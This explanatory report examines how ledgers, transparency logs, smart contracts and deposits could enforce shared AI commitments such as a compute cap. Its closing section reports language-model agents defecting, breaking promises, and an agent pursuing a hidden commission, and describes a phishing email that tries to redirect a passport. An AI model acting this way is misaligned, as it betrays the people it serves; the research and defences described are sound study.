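# Decentralised AI platforms and shared commitments: what blockchain-style and federated systems can and cannot enforce

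## What these systems are and what enforcement involves

Decentralised AI platforms are computer systems that let many parties keep a record, run a program or train a model together without any one of them being in control. Many borrow their design from blockchains, the technology behind Bitcoin. Some researchers think rivals could also use that technology to bind themselves to a shared rule. The rivals might be AI companies, states, or AI agents (programs that plan and act on a user's behalf). Each would accept a limit if the others kept to it, but none trusts the others to do so, and there is no authority they would all trust to check.

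Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a key reason rational actors sometimes fail to cooperate is that they can't make believable promises. They use the term "commitment device" for a mechanism that can enforce a promise, such as a legal contract or escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides have done their part. In one of their examples, future AI agents that build AI systems could promise not to pass certain capability thresholds without adequate safeguards, so long as others promise the same.

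### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a shared promise about AI safety. The White House's December list of the companies names SpaceX instead of xAI. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. President Trump described it as "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

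The September text also had no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in early December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

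Much of what the companies promised happens out of public view. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes one aim of the controls, which is that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A rival has little chance of checking that from outside. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into the models because they are so complex.

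### Five jobs

Enforcing a promise takes at least five separate jobs, and the accord covers them unevenly.

1. Record the promise. Someone has to fix the wording, the signatories and the date, so that no party can later produce a different version. The accord's public text does this, though its wording is loose.
2. Observe conduct. Someone has to find out what the signatories actually do. Under the accord this falls to each company's own team and to an auditor whom the company hires.
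3. Judge a breach. Someone has to compare the facts with the promise and reach a decision that the other parties accept. The accord leaves the review of compliance to a committee of each company's own board.
4. Impose a penalty. Breaking the promise has to cost something. Here the accord offers only embarrassment, and whatever laws would have applied anyway.
5. Withstand override. The arrangement has to hold when a powerful party, perhaps the one about to pay the penalty, wants to cancel or rewrite it. A company that tires of a voluntary pledge needs nobody's permission to drop it.

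The later jobs depend on the earlier ones. Nobody can fairly penalise a breach before someone has judged it, or judge conduct that no one saw. So a system may do one of the five jobs extremely well and still leave the promise unenforced, which is easy to forget when that job is technically impressive.

### The five-developer agreement

A made-up case with round figures helps to keep the jobs apart. Five AI developers, A to E, promise that from 1 January to 31 December 2027 none of them will train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. (The total number of operations is called compute.) Each developer deposits $500 million. A developer that breaks the promise loses its deposit, and the other four receive $125 million each.

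Suppose that one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Then 100,000 chips working together would reach the cap in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A developer could therefore break the promise well within the year, but only with a very large number of chips.

All five would rather live under the cap than race. But each would do better still if it alone exceeded the cap and built a stronger model than the other four, and each knows that the others can work this out too. The promise is more precise than the accord, since a count of operations is a single number, but the counting takes place inside data centres that belong to the party making the promise.

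### Ledgers and consensus

A ledger is a record that many computers keep identical copies of. They agree on each new entry through a fixed procedure called consensus, which has to work even if some of the computers are faulty or their owners are dishonest. The best-known ledger is Bitcoin's list of payments. Bitcoin groups entries into blocks, and each block includes a short fingerprint (a hash) of the one before it, so the ledger is called a blockchain. Validators are the participants who check and approve entries, usually for a reward. On some AI platforms, validators score other participants' work instead.

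Consensus fails when too many participants are dishonest. The classic limit of one third goes back to *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). The paper describes generals who surround an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors, but the loyal ones must all adopt the same plan.

Three generals cannot manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which of them is lying. He has to attack if the commander is loyal, so he must always obey the commander, and the same reasoning applies to Lieutenant 2. A treacherous commander can then make two loyal lieutenants act differently by ordering one to attack and the other to retreat. Lamport and his co-authors extended the result to larger groups,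 showing that coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals.

That proof assumes that generals can lie about what others told them. If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. But this requires them to know when a message has failed to arrive. On the internet, a computer that doesn't reply may be dishonest or just have a slow connection.

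Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, gave a short argument for why the one-third limit then comes back, signatures or no signatures. Take *n* computers, of which up to *f* are dishonest. The dishonest ones may never answer, so the group has to be able to proceed after hearing from *n* − *f*. But the *f* silent computers might be honest and slow, in which case *f* of those that did answer are dishonest. The honest answers, at least *n* − 2*f* of them, must still outnumber the *f* dishonest ones:

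*n* − 2*f* > *f*, and therefore *n* > 3*f*.

If developers A to E each run one computer, *n* is 5 and the ledger can tolerate one dishonest member. Two dishonest members acting together could stall it or split it into conflicting versions, depending on how many votes an entry needs. The ledger would need seven computers to tolerate two. This calculation assumes that the computers fail independently. Castro and Liskov advise giving each one different software, operating system and administrator, because a flaw common to all five would count as five failures.

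Consensus lets the honest computers agree on which entries exist and in what order, but it does not establish whether an entry is true. As Castro and Liskov remark, a dishonest user of a shared file system can still write garbage into a file, and every honest computer will then store the same garbage. Similarly, if developer B enters a false total for its training run, the other four will all store that total.

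Bitcoin had to solve a different version of the problem because anyone may join and nobody has a list of members. Counting one vote per internet address would give control to whoever collected the most addresses. *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the system under the pseudonym Nakamoto, tied votes to computing power instead. To add a block, a computer must search for a number that gives the block a hash beginning with a required run of zeros. The search is slow, but other computers can check the answer almost instantly. This method is called proof of work, and the computers treat the chain with the most work behind it as the real one.

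This scheme is secure only against an attacker with less than half of the computing power. Let *p* be the chance that an honest computer finds the next block and *q* the chance that the attacker does. If *q* is smaller than *p*, an attacker who is *z* blocks behind has a probability of (*q*/*p*)ᶻ of ever catching up. Otherwise, the attacker is certain to catch up. Nakamoto used this to work out how long someone receiving a payment should wait for the chance of a reversal to fall below 0.1%. The wait becomes long well before the attacker reaches half of the power. It is five further blocks against an attacker with 10%, 24 against one with 30%, and 340 against one with 45%, which is more than two days at ten minutes a block.

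An early reader of the Bitcoin proposal objected that criminals already controlled networks of 100,000 hijacked machines or more. Nakamoto replied in a mailing-list post, *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper*, that the honest participants together only need more computing power than any single attacker. An attacker with more power than the honest participants still could not take other people's coins, because honest computers reject invalid entries, but could take back their own recent payments.

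### Public and permissioned ledgers

Bitcoin is a public ledger, whereas a permissioned ledger lets only named parties write entries, so someone has to choose those parties and verify their identities. The US standards agency NIST (2026) lists this work, called identity and access management, as a component of a blockchain system. Members who know each other can use Byzantine consensus and skip the computationally intensive search for hashes.

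The five developers could use either type. If they ran their own permissioned ledger, they would be keeping the record of their own promise. Strangers would keep the record on a public ledger, and they expect to be paid, usually in tokens. A token is a unit that the ledger lists as belonging to someone, who can pass it on by signing an entry with a secret key. The software or device that stores the key is called a wallet. Bitcoin's tokens are its coins, and the computer that adds a block receives new ones. Nakamoto hoped that even an attacker with most of the computing power would earn more by collecting these rewards than by wrecking the system that gives the coins their value.

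Many platforms also use tokens for token voting, in which holders vote on the platform's rules and their votes are weighted by how many tokens they hold. Such a vote is one way to make an override, which is a change people make to a ledger's contents or rules outside the terms of the affected contract.

### Smart contracts and the facts they need

A smart contract is a program stored on a ledger that holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met. In an example from Chan and colleagues, agent A wants to promise agent B a payment under certain conditions. A writes the promise as a program and puts it on the ledger, where B can read exactly what it will do. For the five developers, the contract would hold a $500 million deposit from each, which a developer would forfeit if found to have broken the promise.

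Most of the difficulty is in the "if found" condition. Castro and Liskov's method requires every computer to get the same result from the same step, and so do smart contracts. If a contract looked something up for itself, different computers might get different answers, and their copies would no longer match. The contract therefore has to wait for an oracle, which is any person, device or procedure that enters the facts as data. Chan and colleagues consider the shortage of reliable links to real-world information the main limitation of smart contracts as a way of making commitments.

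An oracle in the five-developer case could draw on two kinds of technical evidence. An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing anything else about the computation. Developer B might use either to support its reported total without showing its rivals the model.

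### Federated systems and shared training

In a federated system, each operator keeps its own data and shares only limited outputs. The five developers could set up the agreement this way, with each keeping its detailed training logs to itself and sending the others one figure per run. A federated system may use a ledger, but an ordinary central server can also collect the outputs.

In federated learning, participants train one model together on data that stays with its owners, who share only model updates. This is attractive because the model can learn from data that owners would never hand over, such as private conversations or readings from cars. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) adds that the data need not cross a border, which could make it easier for countries to work together on AI.

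The same paper distinguishes two terms that policy debates often conflate. Distributed training uses computers at several distant sites, coordinated by a central entity. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, across multiple data centres. In decentralised training, the computers belong to many parties and no central entity coordinates them. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over ordinary internet connections with contributors on different continents.

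Both rest on methods in which copies of a model train separately and exchange updates only occasionally, which can reduce the traffic between them by a factor of up to 500. The copies of INTELLECT-1 synchronised once every 38 minutes. The degree of decentralisation varies. A single server may merge the copies, or one organisation may assign the work and monitor the machines, and by mid-2025 no training protocol was fully decentralised.

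Spreading a run over more sites doesn't change who made the promise. If developer B uses ten data centres, B still coordinates the run, and B signed the agreement. But a decentralised run of more than 10²⁷ operations might have thousands of contributors, none of whom has made any commitment.

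## Shared records that cannot be changed unnoticed

Unlike those contributors, Developer B has signed something, so the other four can ask it for evidence. The most modest request is that B keep a training log that it can't rewrite later without anyone noticing. B can do this without a blockchain and without showing anyone the log in the meantime.

### Committing to a secret

The method relies on hashes, the fingerprints that link Bitcoin's blocks. A hash function turns a file of any size into a hash of fixed length (32 bytes in the widely used SHA-256 standard). The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. So B can send the others the hash of a file today and the file itself next year. The others then hash the file they receive, and if B has changed anything, the result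 won't match the hash B sent earlier.

This is a hash commitment. It keeps a long, unpredictable file secret, but a short, guessable one needs more protection. Suppose B commits to its planned compute for the year, rounded to three digits, such as 8.40 × 10²⁶ operations. A rival can hash all 900 such figures from 1.00 × 10²⁶ to 9.99 × 10²⁶ in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. B should pick a random 32-byte number, called a salt, and hash it together with the figure. The rival would then face 2²⁵⁶ possible salts for each figure, far too many to try. To open the commitment, B reveals the figure and the salt.

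### A million records under one hash

If B hashed a whole year's log as one file, it would have to reveal the whole log to prove anything about one line. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. Say B's software writes an entry roughly every 30 seconds, listing which chips were running and how many operations they performed. That makes 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries over the year.

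B salts and hashes each entry. It then hashes the results in pairs (entry 1 with entry 2, entry 3 with entry 4), which halves the number of hashes, and repeats the process. After 20 rounds, one hash remains, called the root. Changing any entry would change the root.

To show that entry 1 is in the tree, B hands over the entry, its salt and the hash of entry 2. From these an inspector can compute the hash that covers both entries. The inspector then needs the hash covering entries 3 and 4, then the one covering 5 to 8, and so on up the tree, until the calculation arrives at the root. This inclusion proof takes one hash per level:

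20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

Doubling the number of entries in the tree would add only 32 bytes to a proof. Each entry gets its own salt because the proof for entry 1 includes the hash of entry 2. Entry 2's contents might be easy to guess, and without a salt, anyone could check a guess by hashing it and comparing the result.

The log also grows, so B has to show that today's tree still contains yesterday's entries in their original form. Take a tree of four entries with root R₄ that grows to eight. Its new root is

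R₈ = H(R₄, H₅₋₈),

where H is the hash function and H₅₋₈ is the hash covering the four new entries. B hands over H₅₋₈, and anyone who kept R₄ can combine the two and check that the result is R₈. If B had altered entry 3 in the meantime, the old R₄ would no longer fit. This is a consistency proof. Trees of less convenient sizes need a few more hashes, but the number still grows with the levels of the tree and not with its entries.

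### Opening the log a year later

In the five-developer agreement, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Every midnight in 2027, B signs its current root and sends it to A, C, D and E, along with a consistency proof from the night before. Each of them checks the proof and returns a signed and dated receipt.
2. In January 2028 an inspector picks 500 entries at random. B hands over those entries with their salts and inclusion proofs, and the proofs total 320 kilobytes.
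3. The inspector recomputes the root from each entry and compares it with the root on the final receipts.

The receipts serve as timestamps, because an entry must have existed by the date of the first receipt that covers it. Any publication that B can't withdraw would also work, and Nakamoto's Bitcoin paper mentions printing a hash in a newspaper.

If everything matches, the inspector knows that the entries existed by those dates and that nobody has changed them since. B must therefore invent any false entry on the day it is logged, before knowing which entries the inspector will choose or what other evidence will emerge, such as an electricity bill or an engineer's account. That makes lying riskier, but a hash does not show whether a figure is true. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 500 would miss all of them with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But sampling helps only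 if the inspector can recognise a false entry, which takes evidence from outside the log.

The log may also be incomplete. If B never logs a training run, the tree has no gap where the run should be, and finding such runs is a separate problem. B could commit to a finished model's weights in the same way it commits to its log, with the same limits.

### Certificate Transparency

The web has used this design for about a decade, among companies with no particular reason to trust each other. A website's certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to that site, and browsers check it before opening an encrypted connection. Hundreds of organisations called certificate authorities sign these statements, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates.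 Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes this as the wake-up call that led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates.

Treitz (2026) describes the steps in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits a draft of it to public logs, each of which is a Merkle tree. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time. The limit is typically 24 hours for older logs, while Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* sets a maximum of one minute for logs of a newer design. The authority usually puts the timestamps inside the certificate, where browsers look for them. Monitors download every entry, check that earlier entries have not been changed or removed, and alert website owners to certificates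 that name their sites. The owner must then judge whether a certificate is false, since only the owner knows which certificates it requested.

Browser makers set the logging rules. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs timestamps from two logs and a longer-lived one needs three, with at least two separate operators running the logs. Chrome rejects certificates that don't meet these requirements. Firefox began enforcing a similar rule on desktop computers in February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). Treitz found that Safari, Edge and Brave enforce one too. Since 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required authorities to log the draft before issuing the certificate.

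A log's operator can also cheat. The operator could show one tree to monitors and a different one to a victim, and each would see a tree that grew correctly, or could sign a timestamp for a certificate and never add the certificate to the log. Anyone holding the timestamp could expose the omission by demanding an inclusion proof, but Treitz found no browser that does so, partly because the request would reveal to the operator which sites a person visits. Instead, Chrome users who opt in send timestamps to Google, which checks them against the logs. Treitz used a formal proof tool to test whether each arrangement would always identify the guilty party and never blame an innocent one. The basic system met this standard only if the log operator was honest. Adding Google's checks removed the need for that assumption, but an academic proposal for participants to compare their views of the logs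 did not.

### The Symantec case

Symantec was a large American security company whose certificate brands included VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In September 2015, a draft certificate for google.com that Google had never requested appeared in the logs, SecurityWeek reported. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found more in the logs with "a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec announced a further 164 certificates, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. In response, Google required Symantec to support logging for every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

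In January 2017 an independent researcher searched the logs and posted a new list of suspicious certificates. The list led to CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to issue certificates in its name. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* reports 127 confirmed cases there. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in the issuing software, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. Symantec relied on audits of its partners, but didn't notice that CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money. The same could happen under the White House accord, where each company hires its own auditor.

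Google and Symantec disagreed about how serious this was, and the logs could not resolve the disagreement. A Google engineer put the number of wrongly issued certificates at 30,000 or more, and Symantec strongly objected to Google's action (CircleID, 2017). That figure is close to the total that Symantec's four partners had issued, based on the numbers on Mozilla's page. Google was apparently counting every certificate issued without proper supervision, whereas the 127 were those with a confirmed fault. Symantec thought revoking them all would be disproportionate.

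The browser makers decided the matter. Under Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reject Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and all certificates issued from its old infrastructure starting in October 2018. Mozilla planned similar steps for Firefox. Visitors to an affected site would see an error instead of the page, so Symantec's customers had to replace their certificates. Symantec announced that it would sell its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert.

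Of the five jobs, the logs did the recording, monitors and researchers did the observing, and browser makers did the judging and punishing. Browser makers could punish an authority because its certificates are little use if Chrome rejects them. The logs have since made the punishment more precise. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) explains that when Google withdrew trust from the authorities Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, it rejected only certificates whose earliest timestamp was after 31 July 2025. Log operators sign the timestamps, so an authority can't get round this by backdating its certificates.

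### Why the log is nearly complete, and who reads it

An authority could issue a certificate without logging it, but for most purposes this would be pointless, since the major browsers would reject it. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that the design is intended to make authorities log every certificate by having browsers refuse unlogged ones.

A failure in October 2026 shows the value of such records. The certificate authority eMudhra had generated eight signing keys so badly that anyone could work them out and impersonate any website. Such a key should have about 384 random bits, but these had between 3 and 8, according to a report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*. One key was the number 4. The keys had been open to attack since April 2025. A notice with the same title (2026) concluded that nobody had attacked users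 of Chrome, Firefox, Edge or Safari this way, because the logs held no entries for these keys in that period. It could not rule out such attacks on users of the many other programs that accept unlogged certificates.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a new type of certificate that consists of a proof of inclusion in a public tree, so an authority can't issue one without logging it. Google plans to start issuing these certificates publicly in early 2027.

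Training runs have no such check. A model that B trained in secret would work just as well as one it logged, so an empty log would be much weaker evidence about B than it was about eMudhra. The five developers would need someone who, like the browser makers, controls something that models can't do without and withholds it from unlogged ones.

A complete log is also of little use if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a service that Cloudflare runs. All were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates logs itself and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but it missed these until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Cloudflare said that its system didn't raise alerts for numerical addresses, that it had too many certificates to review by hand, and that it had not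 switched on alerts for all its domains. It also called the discovery lucky, because most programs that connect to this kind of service would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had not logged them.

Shared logs can work well when someone monitors them. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) describes how Chrome's security team responded after attackers hijacked websites' addresses under the national domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa in 2026. The team searched the logs for certificates that the attackers had obtained and blocked them.

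### Choosing a kind of record

The five developers could keep their shared record in four ways. The simplest is an ordinary database in which each developer signs its own entries and one operator stores them. The others are a transparency log of the type described above, a permissioned ledger run by the five, and a public ledger such as Bitcoin's.

| Kind of record | Dishonest act it rules out | What someone could still do | Cost |
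|---|---|---|---|
| Signed database | Forging or altering another party's entry | The operator could delete, reorder or backdate entries | Very little |
| Transparency log | Altering or deleting old entries unnoticed | The operator could refuse entries, or show different trees to people who don't compare roots | A reliable operator, and monitors who read the entries |
| Permissioned ledger of five | One member blocking entries or giving the others conflicting versions | Two members together could stall or split the ledger; all five could rewrite it | Five computers with separate software, in constant contact |
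| Public ledger | The five members jointly rewriting their history | An attacker with most of the computing power could reverse recent entries | Fees, waiting time, and dependence on strangers |

Even the transparency log takes work to run. In August 2026, submissions to a log called Tuscolo jumped from about 20 a second to between 100 and 400. About a day later, the log rejected most submissions for half an hour, according to its operator's report, *Tuscolo2026h2 write-path degradation on August 9th* (Valsorda, 2026). It still added each accepted certificate within the promised minute. The five developers' logs would be far smaller, with one entry every 30 seconds.

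Sceptics of blockchains often argue that a few parties who know each other don't need one. This seems right for training logs. Each developer can keep its own log and send the other four a signed root every night. If B sends different roots to A and C for the same night, they can compare the two and use B's signatures to prove the deception. Consensus would add an agreed order of entries across all five logs, but that order hardly matters because B's entries don't compete with D's. Certificate Transparency also works without consensus between its logs, even though authorities issue tens of millions of certificates a day.

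But Certificate Transparency does have a central authority, or a handful of them. Google reserves the right in its log policy to remove a log from Chrome "at any time, and for any reason", and *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) confirms that Mozilla recognises the logs on the list that Google's browser project maintains. Certificate Transparency is therefore good evidence that rivals can share a record without a blockchain, but it does little to show that they can enforce a rule without someone in charge.

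The sceptics also assume that the five developers are checking only on each other. If they made the promise to reassure a government or the public, all five might later want to rewrite the record. They could then sign a new set of receipts, and nobody outside the group would have a copy to compare. They can guard against this with little effort by combining their five roots into a single hash each night and publishing it in a newspaper or on a public ledger, while the logs themselves stay where they are.

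The argument is weakest when the record controls money. The five deposits total $2.5 billion. If B tried to withdraw its share just as the others claimed it, every copy of the record would have to show the same request first, and consensus is designed to ensure that. The developers could still avoid a ledger by leaving the deposits with a bank that all five trusted.

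## Contracts and deposits that make promises binding

The deposits must exceed what a developer would gain by breaking the cap, whoever holds them. In an invented example with two developers, A and B, each earns $800 million over the year if both keep to the cap. If both break it, they race each other and earn $400 million each. If only one breaks it, that developer earns $1.2 billion and the other earns nothing.

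| Profits in $ million (A, B) | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 800, 800 | 0, 1,200 |
| A breaks the cap | 1,200, 0 | 400, 400 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A earns $400 million more by breaking the cap (1,200 instead of 800, or 400 instead of 0), and B is in the same position. So both break it, and each earns half of what it would have earned if both had kept it. A promise alone doesn't change the payoffs in the table.

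### Promises that depend on each other

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) analyses this game, with 1 point in place of each $400 million. In the paper, each player can hand its decision to a contract containing a reaction function, a rule that gives the player's action for every possible action of the other. With two actions, there are four such rules: always keep the cap, always break it, match the other player, or do the opposite.

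Suppose A and B both choose to match. An outcome must fit both rules, so they either both keep the cap or both break it. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players expect the better outcome, so each earns $800 million. Could A gain by switching to another rule?

- If A always breaks the cap, B's contract breaks it too, and A earns $400 million.
- If A always keeps the cap, A still earns $800 million.
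- If A does the opposite of B while B matches A, no outcome fits both rules. The model ranks this below every outcome that can happen.

Neither A nor B can gain by switching, so the pair of matching rules is an equilibrium. It is also the only pair that supports cooperation in this game. If B promised to keep the cap unconditionally, A would break it and earn $1.2 billion.

The assumption that players expect the better outcome matters, because mutual breach also fits both rules. The problem is worse with four or more players, where Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that some set of rules makes any outcome an equilibrium, including terrible ones. They therefore recommend "safe" rules, which never leave a player with less than it could have guaranteed by itself. Matching is safe here, since A can guarantee itself $400 million by breaking the cap and never gets less by matching.

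For groups that invest in something they all share, one proposed rule is that each member matches the average investment of the others, rounded down. Suppose five members can each invest between 0 and 10, and one of them, A, insists on investing 0. If the other four start at 10, each sees an average of 7.5 and drops to 7. The average is then 5.25, so they drop to 5, and then to 3, 2, 1 and 0. A ends up gaining nothing by free-riding, which gives it a reason to invest. But the rule also lets one member who refuses to invest drive everyone else's investment to 0.

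These results need a contract that carries out the action itself. The paper sketches how this could work. Each player submits its rule and deposits the most it might invest. A coordinating contract then finds an outcome that fits all the rules, makes the investments and returns the unused money. Nobody can back out, because they have already handed over the money.

A smart contract can't stop B from breaking a training cap, because B's staff can start a training run in B's data centre without touching the ledger. It can only make a breach expensive by taking B's deposit.

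### How large a deposit has to be

Let *G* be what a developer gains by breaking the cap and *D* its deposit. Let *p* be the probability that a developer who breaks the cap loses the deposit, and *f* the probability that an innocent developer loses it through a false alarm. On average, breaking the cap brings *G* − *pD* and keeping it brings −*fD*. Keeping it is at least as good if

*G* − *pD* ≤ −*fD*, and therefore *D* ≥ *G*/(*p* − *f*).

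The formula holds only if *p* is greater than *f*. Otherwise the developer is at least as likely to lose the deposit by behaving well as by committing a breach, and no deposit will deter a breach, however large it is.

In the example, *G* is $400 million. With a 50% chance of detection and a 2% chance of a false alarm, the deposit must be $400 million/0.48, or about $833 million. If the chance of detection falls to 10%, the deposit must be $400 million/0.08, or $5 billion.

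Joining also has a cost for a developer that never intends to cheat, because the developer may lose its deposit by mistake and can't use the money for anything else in the meantime. If capital costs a fraction *r* per year, the annual cost is (*f* + *r*)*D*, before counting any share it receives of other developers' forfeited deposits. At *r* = 5%, a deposit of $833 million costs about $58 million a year.

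| Chance of detection | Deposit needed | Annual cost of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $455 million | $32 million |
| 50% | $833 million | $58 million |
| 25% | $1.74 billion | $122 million |
| 10% | $5 billion | $350 million |

(All rows assume *G* = $400 million, *f* = 2% and *r* = 5%.)

The last row is close to the point where the agreement stops being worthwhile. A and B each gain $400 million a year if both keep the cap instead of both breaking it. The cost of joining reaches this amount when *p* = 2*f* + *r*, or 9%. If detection is any less likely, a deposit large enough to deter cheating costs more than the cap is worth to them.

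The five developers' deposit of $500 million looks too small by this measure. It would deter a $400 million gain only if the chance of detection were at least 82%. At 50%, it would deter gains of up to $240 million.

The calculation assumes that developers care only about average profits, that the deposit is the only penalty, and that everyone can estimate *G* at the start. The last assumption may be the weakest in AI. If a discovery in June raised the gain from a larger training run to $1 billion, the required deposit at 50% detection would rise to about $2.1 billion, but the contract would still hold only what the developers paid in January. The formula also treats *p* and *f* as fixed, although they depend on how easily a developer can hide a run and on who decides whether a breach occurred.

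### Experiments with AI agents

AI agents could use the same kinds of contract. Chan and colleagues expect software-based commitments to be more useful to agents in the short term than legal threats or social norms, because it is unclear how reliably language models respond to either. But they point out that a user can escape some commitments by shutting the agent down. This works if the commitment is a change to the agent itself, such as training it to take a certain action. Shutting the agent down wouldn't recover money it had already locked in a contract.

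In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, in four games with the same tension as the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. When the models had no way to commit themselves, all except GPT-4o nearly always chose the selfish action.

The researchers then added remedies and measured the results on a scale from 0%, where everyone acts selfishly, to 100%, where everyone cooperates. The average score without a remedy was 7%. Giving models a record of their partners' past behaviour raised it to between 23% and 32%, and letting the same partners play repeatedly raised it to 59%. A mediator who could act on the players' behalf raised it to 70%. Contracts did best, at 80%. Each model proposed a contract that would move points between players depending on what they did. The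 players voted on which contract to use and could then accept or reject it.

The acceptance step matters because payments that each side promises separately don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 proof of this by the economists Jackson and Wilkie. Even with an acceptance step, a bad equilibrium remains in which everyone rejects the contract and acts selfishly.

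*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gave models a harder task, in which they had to work out what they needed from each other. Two players cross a board of 16 squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of its colour, but one player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. Players score 20 points plus 5 for every chip left if they reach the far corner, and nothing otherwise. They can promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, and can break these promises.

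Six models from 2025 played on 80 boards, each against a copy of itself. Without contracts, the models failed to honour 32% of their promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B.

In some games, the players could first spend up to eight turns negotiating a contract. In the coded version, a separate model turned the terms into a list of squares and who would pay for them. Once both players accepted the list, a program made the payments, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. In the natural-language version, instead of making a list, the separate model reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

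Coded contracts raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. The difference was clearest on the 20 boards where neither player could finish without the other's chips. Both players finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with a coded one, but only 46% with a natural-language one.

An agreement could be worse than none, apparently because the models took an incomplete agreement for a complete one and stopped bargaining too early. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the models needed four chips from each other in total, so they still had to make further deals. They proposed only 1.4 of these per game under natural-language contracts, compared with 3.0 under coded contracts. Under natural-language contracts, they also cited the existing contract more often when they turned down a deal (94% of the time, against 74%).

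On the 40 boards where one player could finish alone, coded contracts increased the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. If this carried over to AI developers, a developer with a comfortable lead would have little reason to sign one.

In both experiments, the software running the game moved the points or chips and always had an accurate record of each player's actions, so the detection probability was 1 and there were no false alarms. The experiments are good evidence that models can negotiate useful contracts when enforcement is perfect. They did not test whether contracts still work when an agent can hide its actions, which is the main difficulty with a training cap.

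### Checking each action before it happens

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose blocking breaches instead of penalising them. The agent runs inside a sealed software environment, the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Each time it uses a tool, it must first supply a formal proof that the contract's conditions will hold throughout the action. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The agent does most of the work, because proofs are easy to check but may be hard to find.

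In the main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights away and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock also holds a €300 fee for the agency.

The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the agent would have to prove a false statement to book it, and the Airlock rejects the booking. Later, the agent receives a fraudulent email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. It does both without having to detect the conflict of interest or the fraud. When the trip is booked and the visa granted, the agent proves it has finished, and the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family.

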